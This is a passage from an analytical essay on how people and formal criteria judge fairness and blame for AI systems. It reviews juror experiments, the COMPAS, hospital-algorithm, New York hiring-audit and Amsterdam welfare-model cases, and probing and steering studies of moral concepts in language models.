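In American courts, an AI system can't be at fault because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidental harms, including a scam that used a cloned voice and a leaked manuscript, and divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 36 per cent assigned the AI some fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could bear no fault and asked them to divide the points again.

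Three jurors first divided the points for the leaked manuscript the same way, giving 10 to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, but their second answers were quite different.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Second juror | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Third juror | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second divided it among the other three parties in their original proportions. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's. If the company should take on all the AI's fault, then 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73 per cent) wrongly shifted some of it to the victim or the user. If the second juror's method is the standard instead, the figure is 27 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to the stricter standard, and choosing between the two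 figures requires a view on who should answer for an AI system.

The fixed total also forces someone else's share to rise when the AI is removed from the list of those who can be at fault. Chockler and Halpern's degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total, so removing the AI would not change anyone else's degree. An experiment with a separate scale for each party could show whether the third juror came to think worse of the victim or raised the victim's share only to reach the total.

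The jurors also answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the parties by these answers. In the second round, a higher-ranked party got at least as much fault as a lower-ranked one in 84 per cent of pairs, against 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. Parties with identical answers got shares within ten points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs, against 27 per cent by chance. Such factors therefore predict fairly well who is more at fault, but they predict rather badly the size of each share, which a court needs to divide damages.

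### Which fairness do people choose?

The group criteria of fairness conflict, and Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, proposed to choose among them by finding out which one people already follow. They showed online participants the race, sex and actual outcome of ten imaginary people, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, and asked them to choose the more discriminatory algorithm.

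Suppose two algorithms predict who will reoffend among five women and five men, and one woman and three men go on to do so. The first algorithm flags two women and two men, including the woman who reoffends but only two of the three men who do. The second flags one woman and all five men, and misses nobody who reoffends. Each makes two mistakes. Someone who wants equal selection rates will object to the second algorithm, and someone who wants equal false negative rates will object to the first.

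A program chose each participant's next comparison from 9,262 possibilities, based on their earlier answers, so about 20 comparisons were enough to identify which of four notions fitted their answers best. The table shows the percentage of participants whom the program matched to each notion with a likelihood above 80 per cent. Each scenario had 100 participants.

| | Predicting crime | Predicting skin cancer |
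|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 80 | 73 |
| Equal overall error | 0 | 3 |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2 | 0 |
| Equal false negative rates | 4 | 0 |
| No confident match | 14 | 24 |

Srivastava and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction, that most people would want equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Equal selection rates are also the easiest to see, since one only has to count who was flagged. To check whether people were choosing them to avoid the arithmetic, the researchers gave 20 participants in each scenario all four statistics already calculated. 17 of the 20 participants still followed equal selection rates for crime, but only 9 of the 20 did for cancer. The paper describes the 9 as a majority, although it is less than half.

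The participants knew almost nothing else about the ten people, and one wrote that they wanted to know ages and education. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), people ranked a longer list of criteria. Many put first either counterfactual fairness or equal selection rates among applicants who are alike in legitimate respects, such as the amount they want to borrow. Plain equal selection rates rarely appeared in their top three. The two results may be compatible, because someone who wants equal rates among similar people but doesn't know who is similar can only compare the raw rates.

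People's judgements of fairness also depend on their beliefs about the groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about a system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one case, a model trained only on Race A was 88 per cent accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78 per cent accurate. Participants rated the fairness of a joint system that was 88 per cent accurate for both races, one that was 83 per cent accurate for both, and one that kept the gap. Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models did equally well, or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate the system that kept the gap as fairer.

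That preference is odd, because the first option is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Perhaps participants didn't believe such a system was possible, or took "fair" to mean "what the data would lead us to expect". Tong and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and data-science groups, whose members may think more about training data than most patients do. The study concerns accuracy, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding about selection rates, but it counts against any rule that requires equal statistics regardless of why the groups differ.

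People give more particular answers when they have more time. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, had 26 people without AI expertise assess a credit-rating model while thinking aloud. Participants chose which features to protect, which criterion to apply to each and how large a gap to tolerate. They went well beyond the legally protected features. They also used different criteria for different features and sometimes wanted to design their own, so no single criterion describes what the group wanted. Their limits varied but tended to be stricter than those experts use.

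### What agreement with people can show

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate notion of fairness is "the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context". Hosseini (2023), in *The Fairness Fair*, similarly thinks that human judgement should govern how we divide goods. The democratic case for this is good, since people have to live with the decisions. But Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects that the argument assumes people are fair and agree with each other. Americans, for example, disagree about whether affirmative action in university admissions corrects an injustice or is itself unjust. A survey could establish which view is more common, but a formula fitted to the answers would reproduce any prejudice in them.

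The objection doesn't prevent the experiments from testing whether a definition describes the ordinary concept of responsibility. If a formula gives the lone bystander and each of fifty bystanders the same responsibility, and nearly everyone disagrees, then it doesn't describe that concept. Its author can still argue that the ordinary concept is mistaken. Likewise, someone who thinks the third juror wronged the victim can maintain that criticism after learning how many other jurors did the same.

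Even when a formula is meant only to describe people's judgements, a good fit can hide disagreement among them. Lagnado and colleagues computed their correlations with average ratings. In one case, player A's average rating was 48 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 34, so many participants must have answered far above or below 48. A formula that returned exactly 48 would match the average but might match very few individual answers.

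The studies also cover little of the world. Zultan and colleagues found similar patterns in Jerusalem, London and the United States, but their participants were students and online workers. Of Srivastava and colleagues' participants, 74 per cent were liberal and two-thirds were aged between 25 and 40. The researchers saw little difference between groups, with 80 per cent of liberals and 74 per cent of conservatives following equal selection rates in the crime scenario. But conservatives made up less than a fifth of the participants, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference. We cannot learn from these samples how people judge in a society that holds families answerable for what their members do. Even within the United States, state laws differ on how much a victim who was partly at fault may recover in damages.

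The cases are also short and clearly defined. The rules of the team games state exactly how each player's success affects the result, so everyone works from the same causal model. Lagnado and colleagues expect that people will build different models of richer cases and may legitimately reach different verdicts. The formula has therefore done well in cases where everyone accepts the variables, but much of the dispute over an accident like the Therac-25's is about what the variables are.

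Participants in such studies usually have nothing at stake and little time to reconsider. One participant in Srivastava and colleagues' study found the choices harder than expected and ended by asking, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" Much the same question arises from Chouldechova's theorem, and someone who had thought about it for a week might well have chosen different algorithms.

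## What happened when formal fairness was put to use

Unlike people answering a survey about fairness, defendants, patients, job applicants and people on welfare can lose a great deal if a definition of fairness works badly. Reporters and researchers have traced what happened when institutions applied a score or a ratio to them. In each of the four best-known cases, we can ask whether the problem was the definition, the data, the proxy (a recorded quantity used in place of one nobody can observe) or the institution.

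Case reports can prove that something is possible, so a report from a single hospital is enough to refute the claim that a calibrated score can't disadvantage anyone. We can't use them to estimate how often formal definitions fail, because hardly anyone investigates a lender whose program worked. Most of the reports also lack a record of what people would have decided without the program.

### Two correct sums about COMPAS

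The company Northpointe sells COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 or more as higher risk. The percentages below come from its tables.

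| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the two rows of errors. Northpointe defended the score as about equally accurate for both groups, and the last row supports this. ProPublica replied that the score looks different from the point of view of defendants, particularly those wrongly labelled as future criminals. Both sides' calculations were correct, but because the groups' rearrest rates differed (51 and 39 per cent), no score this inaccurate could have satisfied both sides.

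Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Judges don't have to follow a score, so we can't tell from the 45 per cent how many people went to jail because of their scores.

ProPublica also made a mistake with its data. It kept people who were arrested again even if it had followed them for less than two years, but dropped people followed for equally short periods who had not been arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake hardly affects the false positive rate, which concerns only people who weren't arrested again, so ProPublica's complaint stands. But if the error rates stay the same, the higher-risk label was less reliable than ProPublica's table implies. It was right about 52 per cent of the time across all defendants, not 61 per cent.

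The scores also fail Northpointe's own standard when men and women are compared. Among people labelled high risk (a score of 8 or more), about 61 per cent of men reoffended within two years, but only 48 per cent of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County didn't use. The dispute over race was mostly about how to define fairness, and both sides used arrests as a proxy for crimes. But the county could have tried the women's test without settling any question of moral philosophy, so the gap between the sexes was an institutional failure.

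### A calibrated score for the wrong quantity

American health systems use algorithms to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

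The program was meant for patients with the greatest need for care. Need cannot be measured directly, so the developers had the algorithm predict the next year's medical costs, which insurers record to the dollar. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration by checking whether patients with the same score had the same average outcome regardless of race. Average costs were nearly the same, at $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients at the median score. But Black patients had more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, with 4.8 compared with 3.8 at the 97th percentile, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

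The two results are compatible because Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, discrimination and distrust of doctors. An algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would therefore still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

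People usually quote that figure, but it comes from swapping patients according to how ill they actually were in the year being predicted, which no algorithm can know beforehand. The researchers also trained new models on different outcomes. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic illness. This comparison is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the proxy. The chronic-illness model is less useful to an insurer that wants to find expensive patients, because its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model.

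Doctors corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference.

A count of recorded illnesses is also a proxy for health. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses, in which case the study understates the gap. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings showed a gap in the same direction. The algorithm failed because it used cost as a proxy for health. An auditor who tested its calibration against cost would have approved it, but the same test against health exposed the bias.

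### From a rule of thumb to a definition

Software developers made a different substitution with the American regulators' 80 per cent guideline, known as the four-fifths rule, which compares each group with the one that employers select at the highest rate. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how this became a formula that Feldman and colleagues published in 2015:

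P(yes | minority) / P(yes | majority) ≤ 0.8

Data that meet this condition "have disparate impact", the legal term for unintentional discrimination by a practice that falls harder on one group. Getting from the rule to the formula took four changes:

1. A low ratio stopped being evidence of disparate impact and became its definition.
2. Hiring and similar employment decisions became any decision with a good and a bad outcome.
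3. Race, sex and ethnic group became any attribute with two values.
4. The group with the highest rate became the majority group.

The last change matters when a minority has the highest selection rate. Suppose an employer selects 50 per cent of the majority, 60 per cent of one minority and 42 per cent of another. Under the original rule, the second minority's ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, which would draw regulators' attention. Under the formula, it is 42/50, or 0.84, which would not.

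The result also depends on which outcome we count. If a bank approves 98 per cent of one group and 94 per cent of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96. But the bank refuses 2 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second, so members of the second group are three times as likely to be refused.

Courts rightly give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which take sample size into account. If an employer hires three of four men and two of four women, the ratio of 0.67 could easily be due to chance. If it hires 50 per cent of 5,000 men and 42 per cent of 5,000 women, the ratio is higher, at 0.84, but the difference in hiring rates is almost certainly not due to chance.

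Watkins and colleagues looked at seven software toolkits for testing fairness and found that six suggested the 80 per cent threshold. One described it as a legal requirement. Another, Aequitas, also applied a band of 0.8 to 1.25 to other statistics, including false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, COMPAS would fail that test on false positives, with a ratio of 1.91, and pass it on the reliability of the label, with a ratio of 1.07. Employment law gives no reason to use the band for either. Microsoft's toolkit, Fairlearn, suggested no threshold, so one data scientist using it took 80 per cent from IBM's.

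The definition was wrong because it took a number from the law but left out the circumstances in which it was meaningful. Watkins and colleagues studied papers and documentation, so they show how the mistake spread, but not whether anyone lost or was denied a job because of it.

### New York publishes the ratios

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, avoids two of these mistakes. It compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, and it sets no passing ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers may use an automated tool for employment decisions only if they ensure it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. As *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, the audits measure one kind of bias, for race and gender only, so the audit of a tool that rejected every disabled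 applicant could still show no bias.

If a tool scores applicants, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median. But few employers interview half of their applicants. If a firm interviews only the top 5 per cent, nearly everyone it interviews could be a man even when men and women are equally likely to score above the median and the ratio between their shares is therefore 1.

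Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for the published audits and found 116. *Auditing the Audits* reports that an earlier study of 386 ratios had found 96 per cent of them above 0.8. That result is less reassuring than it looks, because employers didn't record the race or sex of some applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90. It also selects 15 of 60 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 60 were women, the true rate for women is 60 out of 160, and the ratio falls to 0.75, below the 0.80 threshold.

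Audits were found for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their tools.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible ones among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. A better fairness formula would have done little about that,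 because the weakest part of the scheme was its enforcement, which relied on employers to report themselves.

### Amsterdam follows the advice

Dutch officials had strong reasons to be careful. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. When Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, it ran bias tests, consulted outside experts and gave reporters its code. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which Lighthouse Reports investigated with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

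The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The figures for the first version come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
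| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The city chose to equalise the last row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a humane reason, since an investigator can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. But in these data, about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.7 per cent, it would still have flagged about 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, against 26 per cent of the Dutch ones.

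Officials next ran the model on real applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as Westerners, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

The team responded by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had warranted investigation and more weight to those in which one had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the gap in false positives between the two groups, but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also widened a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and everybody else.

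Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality might help migrants as a whole but leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. More fundamentally, he objected to judging people by data about past behaviour at all.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had objected even earlier. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. In March 2022 they asked the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights and only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account of the project, credits the council with "valuable input".

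The city then piloted the model in 2023 on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

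Lighthouse Reports gives a plausible explanation for the excess flags, which is that the threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, it would have wrongly flagged 22 per cent more women than men, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The reporters also had to rely on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

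On this evidence, the pilot failed mainly because of the data. The training cases didn't resemble the people who applied in 2023, and the city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation. But the council's objection would have applied even if the pilot had worked perfectly. Equal false positive shares would have meant that everyone faced the same risk of a needless investigation, and the council thought that the city shouldn't impose the risk in this way. Whether to do so was the city's decision, and it kept building the model after the people affected had said it shouldn't.

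*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Bias that nobody had counted

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had discovered only because it wanted a baseline for the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept. Jiahao Chen, who co-wrote the criticism of the four-fifths formula, asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was less surprised. Her group had always said that the existing system discriminated, and the city now had figures that made the complaint harder to dismiss.

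No individual patient at the hospital could have discovered that Black patients needed one more illness than white patients to get the same score, and the algorithm's designers had taken the obvious precaution of leaving out race. ProPublica's case against COMPAS likewise depended on comparing error rates across groups, which gave Northpointe a specific claim to dispute.

Formal tests have also worked on much simpler systems. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) concerns rules that the Dutch student-finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students to check. The rules contributed to indirect discrimination. The paper presents a way to look for such bias without data on people's group membership, which public bodies often don't have.

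In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and asked public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). A ban would have spared Amsterdam's applicants the pilot but would not have protected them from the caseworkers. A Dutch case from October 2026 suggests how much harm people can do without a model.

An internal analysis at the benefits agency UWV sorted 1,682 fraud files by whether the person's surname was Dutch. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44 per cent of the files and received 74 per cent of the fines. That is about 3.6 times as many fines per file as for people with Dutch surnames.

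This compares selection rates, the crudest of the group criteria. It doesn't prove discrimination by itself, because the files may have differed in how serious the alleged fraud was. Finding out would require comparing similar cases. The analysts recommended further research, and the agency's board had their report from December 2025, but nobody did the research.

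## Moral concepts learned by language models

Whoever writes a formal definition of fairness or blame chooses its variables, and can choose badly. Language models instead pick up moral vocabulary by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In some of that text people call things cruel, fair or irresponsible, so the models have to learn when people use those words. If moral concepts can't be reduced to a finite set of rules, learning them from text may be the only way to get them into a machine. But nobody wrote the learned concepts down, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the model learned.

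### Do different learners find the same concepts?

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has offered a reason for optimism with his natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* summarises it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If so, a neural network and a child would both learn roughly the concept of a tree, because it helps them predict the world.

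In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth discusses information at a distance. In a box of gas, for example, we can't use the position of one molecule to predict anything about the far end of the box an hour later, because collisions have scrambled the information, but we can use the temperature. Any learner that has to make predictions from a distance therefore needs the temperature and can ignore the positions, whatever the predictions are for. *Natural Abstractions* proves several of Wentworth's theoretical results, but it also criticises his research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

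Whether values are among these shared concepts is disputed. Wentworth is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as food and friends, are natural abstractions, but he is less sure about values themselves. Two people who disagree about whether squid is delicious can still agree on what food is, and a learner could predict what each will order without any concept of what is really delicious. A model might likewise learn what promises, injuries and punishments are, and who condemns what, without learning whose condemnation is right.

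Wentworth's quick test for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually work out what someone means from a few examples, without a formal definition. "Human values" seems to pass, but people can also grasp the idea of something impossible. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule meets a certain short list of attractive conditions, yet most people who hear the list can imagine such a rule. They can just as easily imagine a risk score that is fair by every popular criterion, which is also usually impossible. A model that faithfully learned our concept of fairness would also learn the conflict between these criteria.

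A weaker argument seems to fit language models better. Even if unfairness corresponds to nothing natural, people protest, sue and vote over it, so a model trained to predict what people write has to learn how they use the word. This gives us good reason to expect that a model can predict our moral verdicts, but no reason to expect that its own conduct will follow them.

### Delphi

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model with extra training on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. Users could type a situation into a public website and get a short verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reported that people who checked Delphi's answers accepted up to 92.1 per cent of them, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a general-purpose model without the extra training.

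Delphi did surprisingly well on cases where an added detail reverses the moral judgment, which are difficult to handle with written rules. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child wrong. It also said that exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child was wrong. A programmer who wrote an exception for actions that save a child would have to add another to exclude exploding a nuclear bomb.

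Members of the public who tried Delphi soon found that it approved of genocide if the genocide made everybody happy, and that it rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. In the first case, Delphi apparently gave more weight to the phrase about happiness than to the word "genocide", and more varied examples might fix that. The second looks like a prejudice that Delphi learned from what people write, and more text of the same kind would reinforce it.

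By the time the journal version came out in 2025, ordinary chatbots were answering such questions without a special set of judgements to learn from. Delphi's accuracy figure is still a useful warning because it was an average over situations the researchers had chosen, and it gave users no way to tell which regularity had produced a particular verdict.

### Probes, steering and swapped states

A language model represents text at each layer as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can read all of these numbers and change them while the model is running.

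The simplest tool is a probe. We collect activations for sentences about unfair treatment and for neutral sentences, then train a classifier to separate them:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that picks out a direction among them, and *b* is a constant. If the classifier also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about unfairness. One reason to keep probes this simple is that a complicated probe may learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the network (*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, 2026). Even a simple probe can't establish that the network uses the information.

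Steering tests whether a model uses a particular direction in its activations. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations and see whether the model's answers change as expected. If they do, the direction affects the answers, although adding a large multiple may put the network into states it would never reach without steering.

The most demanding test comes from causal abstraction, whose general theory Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Its central condition is that intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening. Jørgensen and colleagues used the same condition to decide when a country counts as a single agent. For a network, the detailed description is its activations, and the summary is a causal model with a few variables.

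In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave it a price range and an amount, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount was within the range. One hypothesis was that the network separately checks whether the amount is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.

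Suppose the first input asks whether $3.50 is between $1.30 and $8.55. Both checks succeed, so the answer is yes. The second asks whether $1.00 is between $2.00 and $6.00, so the lower check fails. The researchers run the first input, but replace the part of the activations that supposedly holds the result of the lower check with its value from the second. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change to no. The share of swaps that turn out as predicted is called interchange intervention accuracy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to search automatically for the right part of the activations, because a variable may be spread over many neurons.

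Wu and colleagues compared four hypotheses about how Alpaca did a task. All four give the right answer to every question, so the answers alone could not distinguish them. The two that involved checking limits scored at least 85 per cent, which was Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. The other two, one of which measured the distance from the middle of the range, peaked at about 72 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for a random choice of activations.

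A price range has no moral content, but researchers could in principle use swaps to test whether a model's moral judgement of a nurse depends on what she knew. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) has already used them to study how models keep track of beliefs.

### How the swap test can mislead

Testing whether a network implements an algorithm requires matching the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and the test is only as good as the limits we put on that matching. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also got a perfect score on the test using language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, for a task that involves working out who in a sentence receives something.

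Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear correspondences, such as a direction in the space of activations, but they may then miss a concept that the network stores in some other way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Engineers who build a circuit specify which voltages count as 1, whereas researchers look for a correspondence after the network has been trained, and they will find one if they allow enough complexity.

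*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that the usual score compares only the final outputs and ignores the simple model's variables and causal graph. This is a serious gap for moral concepts. A model could track whether a story is sympathetic to a nurse, rather than what she knew, and still clear her after every swap that should clear her. The score would reveal the difference only if the test included stories in which the two would lead to different verdicts.

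### Moral concerns as directions

Most of the recent work on moral concepts uses probes and steering. Much of it starts from Moral Foundations Theory, a proposal by psychologists that moral judgement draws on distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five moral concerns in 14 models, seven of which had been trained only to predict text. They computed a direction for each concern from short invented scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In each of those seven models, all five directions separated the posts better than chance, though some did so only weakly. The threshold that all 35 results cleared is equivalent to ranking a pair of posts correctly 55 per cent of the time, which is too low to support the paper's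 description of the models' moral concepts as "isomorphic to human judgment".

The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant changed the directions differently in each developer's models. It made care much easier to separate in one Llama model and made all five concerns harder to separate in one Qwen model. Steering shifted answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the strength of the steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. However, a model that endorses statements about fairness on a questionnaire may still treat people unfairly.

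Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the angles between six such directions. The average was about 75 degrees, compared with about 89 degrees for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The six directions would coincide if a model had only a general signal for moral subjects, and would be at right angles if it stored six unrelated topics. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common. Reblitz-Richardson concedes that the common part may be emotional intensity, which would make it much less interesting.

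The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one cluster and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this, but there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so the test could not have reached the usual level of significance. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different clusters.

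Similar directions for moral concepts in models from different companies are weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. These companies train on much the same internet text, which could explain the similarity. Finding similar directions in learners with very different sources would be stronger evidence.

### Responsibility and blame, asked separately

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the formal definitions of responsibility. It gave 32 models 7,639 questions about how responsible somebody was for a bad outcome, or how much they were to blame. Each answer was "no", "low", "medium" or "high". In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose. The platoon leader and the soldier who carries out the order both know that people are working in the chosen building,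 but the general does not.

The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the human answers 58 per cent of the time. A small classifier that the researchers trained for the task scored 43 per cent on responsibility and 32 per cent on blame. The human answers came from two psychology experts, and the researchers kept only the questions on which both gave the same answer. The models therefore missed cases that were clear enough for the experts to agree on, although two experts are weak evidence of what people in general think. The experiments comparing formulas with ordinary people's ratings used far more judges.

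Most models matched the level of responsibility more often than the level of blame, but they were better at ranking people by blame. If the experts rate the general medium, the platoon leader high and the soldier medium, a model that rates them low, medium and low has ranked everyone correctly but got every level wrong, and the levels matter to a court that has to divide damages.

The researchers then probed five smaller models for five factors that psychologists think people use: whether the person acted deliberately, acted freely, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. In the better models, probes detected deliberateness and duty with close to 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Steering along those two directions also had the most consistent effects. Strengthening either one raised the model's judgements and weakening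 it lowered them, more reliably than steering in a random direction did. Steering along the direction for the ability to prevent the outcome had the fewest effects.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness depends on what the agent could have prevented and leaves out duty. The concept learned by the five models is almost the reverse. It seems to include duty without anyone having added it, and it may only weakly reflect what the agent could have prevented. But the models were small, and a steering test can fail because the probe found a poor direction, so it would be rash to conclude that larger models ignore what people could have prevented.

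### Bad code, bad advice

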